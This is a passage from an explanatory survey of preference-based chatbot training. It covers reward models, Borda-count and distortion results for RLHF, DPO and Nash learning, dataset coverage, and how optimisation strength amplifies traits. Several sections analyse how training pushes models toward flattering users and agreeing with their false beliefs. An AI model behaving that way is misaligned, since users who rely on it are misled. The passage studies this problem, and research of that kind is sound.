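The two rows lead to very different chatbots. If the base policy writes each response a quarter of the time and β = 1, training on the upper row produces C or D in half of all answers, while training on the lower row produces them in less than 5%. A modest number of comparisons between B and C would settle which row is right, but even a million more judgments of the same two pairs would not.

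The reward model scores every response, even when the feedback doesn't cover it, because it generalises from other prompts and from what the network learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence on what determines those scores. They built reward models on two base models, Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings, and used them to score every entry in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the base models before any preference training.

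On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed only during the first third of training. In another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference, and even then reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two. Since the human choices were the same for every base model, the remaining difference must have had another source. Preference data presumably contain few one-word answers to questions like these, so pretraining could still influence how the networks scored them. However, the experiment doesn't isolate pairs like B and C, and Christian and colleagues measured reward scores without training language models to maximise them.

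Annotators also cannot reveal a preference for a quality if the responses they compare do not differ in it. If every candidate reply to a grieving user is secular, nobody can choose a religious one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for analysing datasets that separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those that annotators express.

To measure how large the problem is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular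 and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers.

People's average choices were spread widely around the middle of both dimensions, but almost all of the models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range.

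Some of the variation among people is probably noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or perhaps seven on each. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would typically land about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, so some of the people outside the models' range may be there by chance. But this noise cannot explain why all 21 models leaned the same way when people did not.

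This matters for training because developers usually sample their candidate responses from such models. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses independently from one model, on average only 15% of sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently write such answers but rarely did by default.

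The researchers then tested whether the missing candidates affect training. For the opening prompts in PRISM, they prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and deliberately diverse responses that the Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o picked the preferred response as a simulated annotator who always favours one value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either of the two independently sampled sets beat their original versions only about as often as expected by chance, while those fine-tuned on the diverse set won about 70–90% of the time.

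These results are the clearest evidence here that a gap in candidate responses changes the trained model. Averaging played no part, because the feedback came from a single simulated annotator with fixed values. That feedback could not teach the model those values when the candidates hardly differed on them. The same GPT-4o judge chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the win rates may not match human judgments. But all three sets used the same judge, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

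The team then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For each opening prompt, annotators saw one ordinary Llama response and three responses that a model had written to differ from one another. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. By comparison, the Helpful and Harmless dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, with one annotator for each prompt.

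### What the base policy never writes

The base policy limits the trained model even when the reward is right. The closed form multiplies base probabilities, so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose the base policy gives a certain answer once in a million attempts and all its other answers have equal scores. At β = 1, the rare answer would need to score 13.8 higher than the others to make up half of the trained model's output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would have to prefer it in all but one of every million comparisons. Best-of-N with 16 draws would not help much either, because the answer would appear among the draws only about once in 60,000 tries.

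*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses how well a dataset must cover the possible responses for training to succeed. It measures coverage by dividing the probability that a policy gives a response by that response's share of the dataset. If a policy gives a response 10% of the time and the response makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100. If the response never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite. "Global coverage" requires the ratio to stay below a fixed limit for every response and every policy. The paper proves that DPO needs this demanding condition to guarantee the best policy. Online reinforcement learning, which draws new responses from the model as it trains, needs coverage only for policies close to the base policy.

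In the short story example, DPO's loss depends only on how the model divides its probability between responses A and B, and between C and D. The loss stays the same if the model moves probability from one pair to the other, or to a fifth response that no annotator saw. An online method can detect this drift in the model's own samples and penalise it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps DPO's fixed comparisons and adds a drift penalty calculated from fresh samples.

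Fresh samples don't come with fresh human judgments, though. In ordinary RLHF the reward model scores them, and its score for an unfamiliar kind of response may have no more evidence behind it than its prediction for B against C. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested an online method, GRPO, which likewise stayed close to chance with the standard candidates. GPT-4o scored GRPO's new responses by comparing them with responses in the dataset. If both sets expressed much the same values, the comparisons probably provided little useful training signal.

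### What a forced choice leaves out

A Bradley–Terry model learns only from differences between scores, so it treats the less bad of two bad responses the same as the better of two good ones. This matters a great deal in the Helpful and Harmless data. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. Each auditor judged separate conversations, so nobody measured how often they would have agreed. Still, the proportions fit the results of training GPT-2 on this data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs after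 training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone.

Annotators must also choose when they see no real difference between two responses. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on the same dataset. In 26% of 160,800 pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response the annotator had rejected, down from 43% before it was trained on these data. The researchers call this "alignment resistance", but inconsistent choices by annotators explain much of it. GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers used to label the responses, found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. An annotator who picks their preferred response 80% of the time, as in the calculation above, would disagree with even a perfect reward model on 20% of pairs.

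Where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had also agreed with them both before and after training. Its agreement fell to 34% on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the annotators both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the human labels may be noisy in these cases, although the two language models may share a bias. The study tested a reward model and did not examine the effects on a chatbot.

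Choosing between two good responses has the same problem. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. Their example of a question that might have several valid answers is when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya did so in 1957, but Malaysia in its present form dates from 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. Picking a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses, and on 41% of prompts, responses tied for first place.

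Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a sign of coexisting cultural perspectives. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved response. The 79% therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the case for distinct cultural perspectives depends on participants' written reasons. The study trained no model, and its choice of a single winner discards more information than a reward model would, because a reward model could give two equally popular responses similar scores.

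Forced choices also leave out what annotators mean by a good answer. PRISM participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded all 1,500 replies in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". A choice between two responses would not show which of these an annotator had in mind, and it might not even favour accuracy. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, the researchers found two in which the participant picked the response with the most factual errors. They suggest that such choices could help explain why models still make things up, but this is conjecture, because it rests on two cases and no training experiment.

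Many participants also attached conditions to their preferences, such as wanting the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that binary comparisons cannot capture such rules. That seems too strong, because the reward model takes the prompt as input. If the data include prompts with and without the request, the model can learn the difference from annotators' choices. Comparisons cannot capture a condition that never appears in the prompt, such as the user's age. Some disagreements would remain even with better prompts. Of the participants who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% did not, and an annotator from each group could reasonably choose differently between the same two responses to the same prompt.

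## What does one reward model learn from annotators who disagree?

Averaging deals well with random mistakes. Suppose one answer to a prompt is accurate and the other flatters the user. Of the annotators, 70% read both carefully, and 70% of those choose the accurate answer, so they give it 49% of all choices. The other 30% choose at random, so half of them add another 15%, for a total of 64%. The accurate answer still wins, though with less than the 70% it would get from careful readers alone. A Bradley–Terry model would fit a score gap of 0.58 between the two answers instead of 0.85.

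If the careless 30% instead always choose the flattering answer, the accurate answer wins only 49% of comparisons, all from careful readers, and the ranking flips. More feedback of this kind makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 100 comparisons, the accurate answer would still get a majority by luck about 38% of the time, but with 10,000, only about 2% of the time.

Annotators who choose at random can't flip the ranking as long as at least one annotator reads carefully. Annotators who all lean towards flattery flip it once they make up more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the workforce. So the direction of the errors matters more than their frequency, but the retests described earlier mostly measured frequency.

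### Hidden context

That example has a right answer, but often annotators want different things and nobody is mistaken. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both situations as cases of hidden context, which covers who the annotator is, which criterion they applied, facts they knew that the reward model doesn't receive, and passing lapses of judgment. In the paper's formal model, a response's utility (how much it is worth to someone) depends on both the response and the context. In any given context, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. The chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is the share of contexts in which A has the higher utility, with ties counting as half.

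The same paper includes an experiment on hidden criteria. The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness data in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. In each pair, one reply was safe and the other complied. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. However, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts only about half the time, roughly the same as chance.

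In the original dataset, a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly provocations. The researchers therefore made the problem harder by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment shows what happens when a criterion is hidden, but not how often criteria are hidden in practice.

### The Borda count theorem

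Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what a reward model learns in general when context is hidden. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating a response picked at random from the full set. The set includes the response itself, and a match against itself counts as half a win. With m responses,

Borda count of a = (1/m) × the sum, over all responses b, of P(a chosen over b).

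Under the theorem, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts, with or without the usual penalty on large scores. This assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often. It also assumes that the order of the two responses on the screen doesn't affect which one annotators choose, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

The proof starts from the point where fitting stops. At the best fit, the slope of the likelihood with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every response a

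sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum of P(a chosen over c),

where both sums run over all the other responses c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Now take two responses, one with a higher score than the other. The model gives the higher-scoring one a better chance against every third response and a better-than-even chance against its rival, so it predicts more wins for it in total. Since predicted and actual totals match, the higher-scoring response must really have won more often. The same argument works in reverse.

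### When choices hide how much people care

To show why this matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company with a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom are well off, which responses they prefer. Most prefer other responses to one that explains the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but hurts the students who need the money.

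They give no figures, so the utilities here are made up for illustration. 80% of customers have high incomes and 20% have low incomes.

| | A: essay advice | B: campus visits | C: Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 80% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Utility to the 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Average utility | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Borda count | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

C has the highest average utility but the lowest Borda count. Everyone prefers A to B, and 80% prefer both of them to C. Each option gets a half-win against itself, so A scores (0.5 + 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.77, and C scores (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.30. A choice of C over A counts the same whether C is worth slightly more or ten times as much. If the grant were worth 0.11 to low-income students instead of 1.00, none of the Borda counts would change.

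The fitted scores also don't match the votes. With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives B 0.70 and A 2.60. These scores predict that A would beat C 93% of the time, although only 80% of annotators chose A, and that A would beat B 87% of the time, although every annotator chose A. This happens because a Bradley–Terry model has to match each response's total wins, even if that means getting individual pairs wrong. How far training then pushes the chatbot towards A depends on the optimisation strength β.

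Put another way, each person's utilities become places in that person's own ranking, and the reward model orders responses by their average place. This shrinks extreme preferences. That is a loss in this example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could be a safeguard elsewhere, because a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. Averaging utilities also assumes that a value of 1.00 means the same for two different people, which no comparison can check. The example is therefore a strong objection to pooled comparisons only for someone who already accepts that the grant matters far more to poor students than essay tips do to rich ones. Such a claim is easy to accept about college aid but may not be about contested opinions.

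### When averaging recovers average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model does rank responses by average utility if hidden context makes each response's utility vary around its own average independently of the others and with the same distribution. Small differences between two responses' deviations must also be possible. Under these conditions, a response with a higher average is more likely to be preferred over any given alternative than a response with a lower average, so it has a higher Borda count.

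The college example meets neither condition. Most people value A slightly above its average and a few value it far below, while the reverse is true of C. A person's deviations from the two averages are also correlated, because both depend on income.

A reward model can also misrank responses when the errors cancel for each one. In a simulation, the researchers numbered a set of options from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at exactly its number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth double their number in half the contexts and nothing in the other half, so their average value was still their number. The learned scores nevertheless closely followed the Borda count, which works out to 0.90 for an option just below 0.8 and only 0.55 for the option numbered 1, which has the highest average value. The divisive options lose nearly all their comparisons in half the contexts, and in the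 other half their wide wins count no more than narrow ones.

### The ranking depends on what else is compared

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model can fail to give the highest score to the response most people favour, even when that response also has the highest average utility. In their example, response X has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Y has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and Z has a utility of 2 for everyone. X beats both rivals by 60 to 40 and has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z. But Y beats Z by 90 to 10, which lifts Y's Borda count to 0.60, above X's 0.57, so the reward model scores Y highest.

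Without Z, X beats Y by 0.55 to 0.45. So which of the two scores higher depends on whether the dataset included Z, which both of them beat.

The ranking also depends on how often each response appears. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a version of the Borda count that weights each opponent by how often it appears. In the college example, suppose essay advice (A) makes up 80% of the responses drawn for comparison, and campus visits (B) and the grant (C) make up 10% each. C's count becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, and B's becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.13. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the grant moves from last place to second because most of B's matches are now against A, which everybody prefers to B.

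Developers often sample these responses from a language model, so that model's habits affect how the reward model ranks other responses. Sampling also affects rankings on public leaderboards. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

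### Reasons to misreport

Under the Borda count, voters can sometimes get a better result by lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that annotators can too. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to C, 49% prefer C to A, and everyone ranks B last. A wins with a Borda count of 0.670 to C's 0.663. Now suppose some of C's supporters, making up 3% of all annotators, falsely choose B over A but answer truthfully about C. A's count falls to 0.660, and C wins.

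This works only if training pushes the model toward the highest-scoring response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a different setting, annotators cannot gain by lying. In that setting, the released model faces the same mix of two-way choices that annotators saw in training, and it picks each option with the probability it learned. Each annotator always answers the same question the same way, and annotators' utilities are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. Pooled training then gives each annotator the same welfare they would get if a randomly chosen annotator answered each question. Under that rule, a supporter of C who falsely chose B over A would only make the model pick B more often when its options were A and B.

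Real chatbots are somewhere in between. They write their own responses instead of choosing between two supplied ones, and training pushes them towards high scores without fully maximizing the score. Neither result shows that annotators actually lie. Contractors paid by the task may not care what the finished model says, though people who rate the chatbot they use every day might.

### How much can averaging cost?

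If annotators always choose the response they prefer, their comparisons contain no information about how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In both, response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so it is better on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. Both populations split 50 to 50, so no method that uses only their votes can determine which response is better on average in each population.

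But if people waver over small differences and are decisive about large ones, the choice frequencies contain some information about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues model this by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry model, in which utilities range from 0 to 1 and the person chooses x over y with probability σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))). The multiplier s is β in the paper, renamed here to avoid confusion with the optimisation strength. A larger s makes people more likely to choose the response they value more. At s = 5, they choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, but a response worth 0.60 over one worth 0.50 only 62% of the time.

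In the college example at s = 5, the high-income majority waver between essay advice and the grant, while low-income students almost always choose the grant. The vote between A and C is nearly tied, and C's Borda count is 0.516 against A's 0.521. At s = 4, C comes first. The reward model does better for low-income students because the majority are unsure which answer they prefer. This kind of inconsistency therefore helps the model, unlike the careless reading described at the start. The small retest of chatbot comparisons described earlier is weak evidence that people do waver more when their preference is slight.

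To measure what is still lost, Gölz and colleagues use distortion, the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 1 means the trained policy is optimal, and 2 means people get half the average utility they could have had. In the college example, always giving essay advice has a distortion of 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. A method's distortion is its highest distortion over all possible populations, with unlimited comparisons.

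### The loss no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

At s = 5, this is about 2.5. The proof constructs a population in which every vote is a tie. In one such population at s = 5, about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority choose the special response 99.3% of the time, and the majority choose it 38% of the time. Together they choose it in exactly half of all comparisons, and the other responses also tie with each other. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special response, so with many candidates any method will usually miss it. Yet its average value is 0.20, about 2.5 times the others' average of 0.08.

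The votes tie because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but their choice probabilities are only about four times as far from 50%.

A method could avoid this limit if each person made several comparisons, because the data could then show that the same people kept choosing the same response, whatever the alternative. The limit still applies to any method that gives little or no probability to a response that loses a majority vote against every other response, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF is such a method. InstructGPT's rankings did contain several judgments from the same person, but the standard way of fitting a reward model doesn't use that information.

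### Bounds for RLHF and for Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues prove that when RLHF has no limit on drift from the base policy, its worst-case distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable factor. They also prove a lower bound that is always above this factor and close to twice as large when s is large. At s = 5, the bounds put RLHF's worst case between 3.5 and 6.4. DPO has the same distortion because it reaches the same policy.

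A limit on drift can make things much worse. Suppose users ask for a cover letter, and the possible responses are a full draft, an outline and a joke letter. About 94% of users value the draft at 1, the outline at 0.2 and the joke at 0. The other 6% want only the joke, which they value at 1. At s = 5, people prefer the outline to the joke 69% of the time, but they prefer the joke to the draft 6.9% of the time and the outline to the draft only 4.8% of the time. If 95% of the responses drawn for comparison are full drafts, nearly all the evidence about the outline and the joke comes from comparisons with the draft, so the reward model scores the joke above the outline.

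This matters only when training can't move the model to full drafts. Suppose the base policy almost never writes one, perhaps because the comparisons came from a stronger model. With a tight limit on drift from the base policy, training can do little except choose between outlines and jokes, and it chooses jokes. Average utility is then 0.06, lower than the achievable 0.19 by a factor of about 3. Gölz and colleagues prove that this factor grows exponentially with s in cases like this. In their construction, it is about 220 at s = 10. If the developer pairs responses in a correlated way, such as always comparing particular responses with each other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

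These cases depend on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the base policy writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without that mismatch. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) summarises a more favourable result by Kazusato Oko and colleagues. If both responses in every comparison come independently from the base policy, and the developer caps extreme reward scores, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to s. That is the same rate as the unavoidable loss, though possibly with a larger constant. Much of the negative findings about RLHF therefore concerns how developers collect comparisons, not the use of a reward model.

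Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses how often people prefer one response to another, instead of a score for each response. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes it as a symmetric game between two players. Each player picks a policy within the permitted drift, and its payoff is the chance that its response wins minus the chance that it loses. The trained model uses an equilibrium strategy, a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. Without a limit on drift, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, a single score per response cannot represent the cycle, but NLHF can choose randomly among the three responses.

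NLHF's worst case exactly equals the unavoidable factor, whichever pairs people compare and whatever the base policy or the drift limit. The proof is short. Gölz and colleagues replace the logistic curve with straight lines that bound it, which at s = 5 gives, for any two policies x and y,

win rate of x over y − 0.5 ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of x) − 0.493 × (average utility of y).

Let x be the NLHF policy and y the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since no permitted policy beats x, the left side is at least zero. The average utility of y is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 (about 2.5) times that of x. RLHF's upper bound is the square of this ratio because its proof uses the same inequality twice.

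NLHF has a better worst case than RLHF, but it isn't better for every population. In the college example, if each annotator's choices never waver, essay advice beats both alternatives in a majority vote. NLHF would then always give essay advice, as would RLHF optimized as far as possible, and low-income students would be no better off.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A distortion bound describes the worst possible population. It doesn't show how common such populations are or what happens on a typical prompt, so NLHF's lower worst-case factor doesn't mean that it would do better than RLHF on real feedback. The theory also relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the annotators are a random sample of the users and that everyone's choices follow their preferences equally closely. It treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out what a reward model learns from similar prompts.

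Brodkey and colleagues treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and generated one comparison per person. In the main test, these comparisons followed the ratings exactly, a setting in which the worst-case bound for NLHF is infinite. They compared what each of six overlapping groups got from NLHF with what it would have got from its own best fixed mixture of coffees. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group still got about 78% of what its best mixture would have given. But serving the four coffees equally often did better by this measure, at 1.12. NLHF raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. They did not test RLHF, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing a response.

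Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person's preferences can lose almost all the achievable utility when a few people care intensely about something and most others lean slightly the other way. But they did not find this pattern when they fitted each person's preferences in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In those datasets, the random rule lost only a limited share of the best possible average utility. On this evidence, populations like the one in the college example may be unusual. However, the fitted preferences came from people's choices and a small set of features, so they would not have reflected a need that rarely affected those choices or that the features left out.

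They also used choices by 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, the five-country chatbot dataset described earlier, to simulate the effects of several ways of combining preferences. Pooled RLHF left some annotators worse off than a model that picked between responses at random. So did the policy with the highest possible average utility. That policy has a distortion of 1 by definition, so distortion cannot measure this problem.

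## How does optimisation turn a slight bias into a strong one?

Optimisation determines how far a model moves towards the kind of response that scores higher once annotators' choices are pooled. In the example above, 30% of the annotators were careless. When they chose at random, the accurate answer won 64% of comparisons. If a model starts out giving the accurate and the flattering answer equally often, training at an optimisation strength of β = 10 would make 99.7% of its answers accurate. When the careless annotators always chose flattery, the flattering answer won 51% of comparisons. Training the same starting model at β = 10 would then make 60% of its answers flattering, and training at β = 100 would make 98% flattering.

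Optimisation amplifies a reward advantage for accuracy in the same way as one for flattery, so it is not harmful in itself. Whether it does harm depends on the reward tilt, which is the average score of responses with a given trait minus the average score of responses without it.

### One vote at different strengths

In the vote on the short story, 60 of 100 annotators preferred praise to criticism, which gives praise a tilt of 0.405. Under the closed form described earlier, training multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5 to the power β. The outcome also depends on how often the base policy wrote praise.

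| Praise in the base policy | After training at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 99.6% |

Only one of the nine results matches the annotators' 60%. By β = 10, praise makes up at least 94% of answers whatever the starting point, and the 40 annotators who wanted criticism have almost no effect on what the model writes.

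Developers typically use settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They calculate that at β = 10, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. This is the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. The scale of the scores matters too, because halving every score and doubling β produces the same model.

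### Which traits spread

Responses differ in many ways at once, so a trait such as agreeing with the user appears in responses with all sorts of scores. Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens to such a trait in general. Let g be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for a response without it. The closed form gives each response a weight of exp(β × r), and Z is the average weight under the base policy. After training, the trait's share is the base policy's average of g × exp(β × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the original share, which is the average of g, leaves

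change in share = [average of g × exp(βr) − (average of g) × (average of exp(βr))] / Z.

The part in square brackets is the covariance between the trait and the weight, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in responses with above-average weights, whatever the reason. If annotators reward thorough answers, and the base policy's thorough answers also happen to flatter more, flattery will become more common even though no annotator chose an answer for its flattery.

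The formula becomes easier to use if p is the trait's share in the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of responses with and without it. Then Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

For the short story at β = 1, if the base policy praises half the time, the rise in praise is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.5 − 1)/1.25 = 0.10, from 50% to 60%. If the base policy already praises 80% of the time, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the rise is less than six percentage points.

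Weak optimisation barely amplifies a trait that the base policy almost always or almost never shows, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification nearly vanishes in such cases, but this does not hold under strong optimisation. With a 60/40 vote in its favour, a trait found in 1% of responses rises only to 1.5% at β = 1. At β = 10 it reaches 37%, because the difference between the weights has grown enough to outweigh the small p(1 − p).

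When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change simplifies to

change in share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt.

At β = 1, this predicts a rise of 10.1 points for the short story, and the true rise is 10. At β = 5, it predicts a praise rate of 101%, which is impossible. The sign of the tilt therefore shows which way training first moves the model, but not always the final result.

The final result can differ because exponential weights favour the very highest scores. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a case like this one. A base policy agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. Of the corrections, 99% score 0 and 1% are outstanding and score 3. The tilt is 0.97 in favour of agreement, and training at β = 1 raises agreement to 70%. But agreement falls to 60% at β = 2 and 20% at β = 3, because the few outstanding corrections receive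 a growing share of the weight.

The reverse can also happen. If the corrections all score 1 and the rare outstanding responses are ones that agree, agreement falls to 30% at β = 1 and then rises to 80% at β = 3. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training had reduced the problem.

### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N depends on the order of the scores instead of their size. Let U be the share of base-policy responses that score no higher than a particular response. That response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so its overall weight is N × U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues then subtract the original share, as before, and get

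change in share = N × covariance of g and U^(N−1).

Unlike the formulas for β, this one is exact, as long as scores never tie.

If 20% of a model's responses flatter the user and these always score higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of N sampled responses will be free of flattery only if all N are. The probability of that is 0.8 to the power N, so the share of selected responses that flatter rises from 20% to 59% with N = 4 and to 97% with N = 16.

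A slight, unreliable advantage can become a large one when the highest-scoring of N responses is chosen. Suppose that half of all responses flatter the user, with scores spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, and the other half are plain, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many plain responses outscore many flattering ones, but the top 5% of all responses are flattering. If any of the N responses comes from that top 5%, a flattering response is chosen. Otherwise, the two kinds are about equally likely to be chosen. The chance of choosing a flattering response is 59% with N = 4, 78% with N = 16 and 98% with N = 64. The rise would be smaller if both groups included some of the very highest scores.

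### From annotators' choices to a tilt

To find the source of the bias, Shapira and colleagues looked at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If annotators choose the agreeing response with probability P, the log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 when P = 0.5 and 0.405 when P = 0.6. The mixed-pair bias is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, weighted by how often the base policy writes each response.

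If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the population's choices exactly, the score gap within every pair equals the log-odds of the vote. Averaging both over the mixed pairs gives a reward tilt equal to the mixed-pair bias. The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on opposite sides of the same argument. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side could therefore still teach a model to agree with users on both sides.

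Annotators can choose the agreeing response most of the time without producing a tilt towards agreement, because the tilt depends on average log-odds, which give a lopsided loss more weight than a narrow win. If 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all mixed comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095, a slight tilt against agreement.

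Shapira and colleagues prove their point with a case like this one, but the negative tilt reduces agreement only when optimisation is very weak. Training soon discards the dangerous responses and keeps the popular ones, so by β = 1 agreement has risen from 50% to 57%. The reduction lasts if the exceptions are among the corrections instead. If 90% of corrections lose to agreement by 60 to 40, and the other 10% win 99% of the time, agreement again wins 54% of comparisons and the tilt is again −0.095. But agreement now falls to 9% at β = 1 and keeps falling as β grows.

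Groups of people who disagree often make choices that no Bradley–Terry model can fit, as in the college example. For these cases, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

reward tilt ≥ mixed-pair bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the fitted model's average error on mixed pairs, and both the true and the fitted probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. For example, if δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, any bias above 0.22 in log-odds guarantees a positive tilt. A 60/40 split exceeds this threshold, but a 55/45 split has log-odds of only 0.20, so a positive tilt is not guaranteed.

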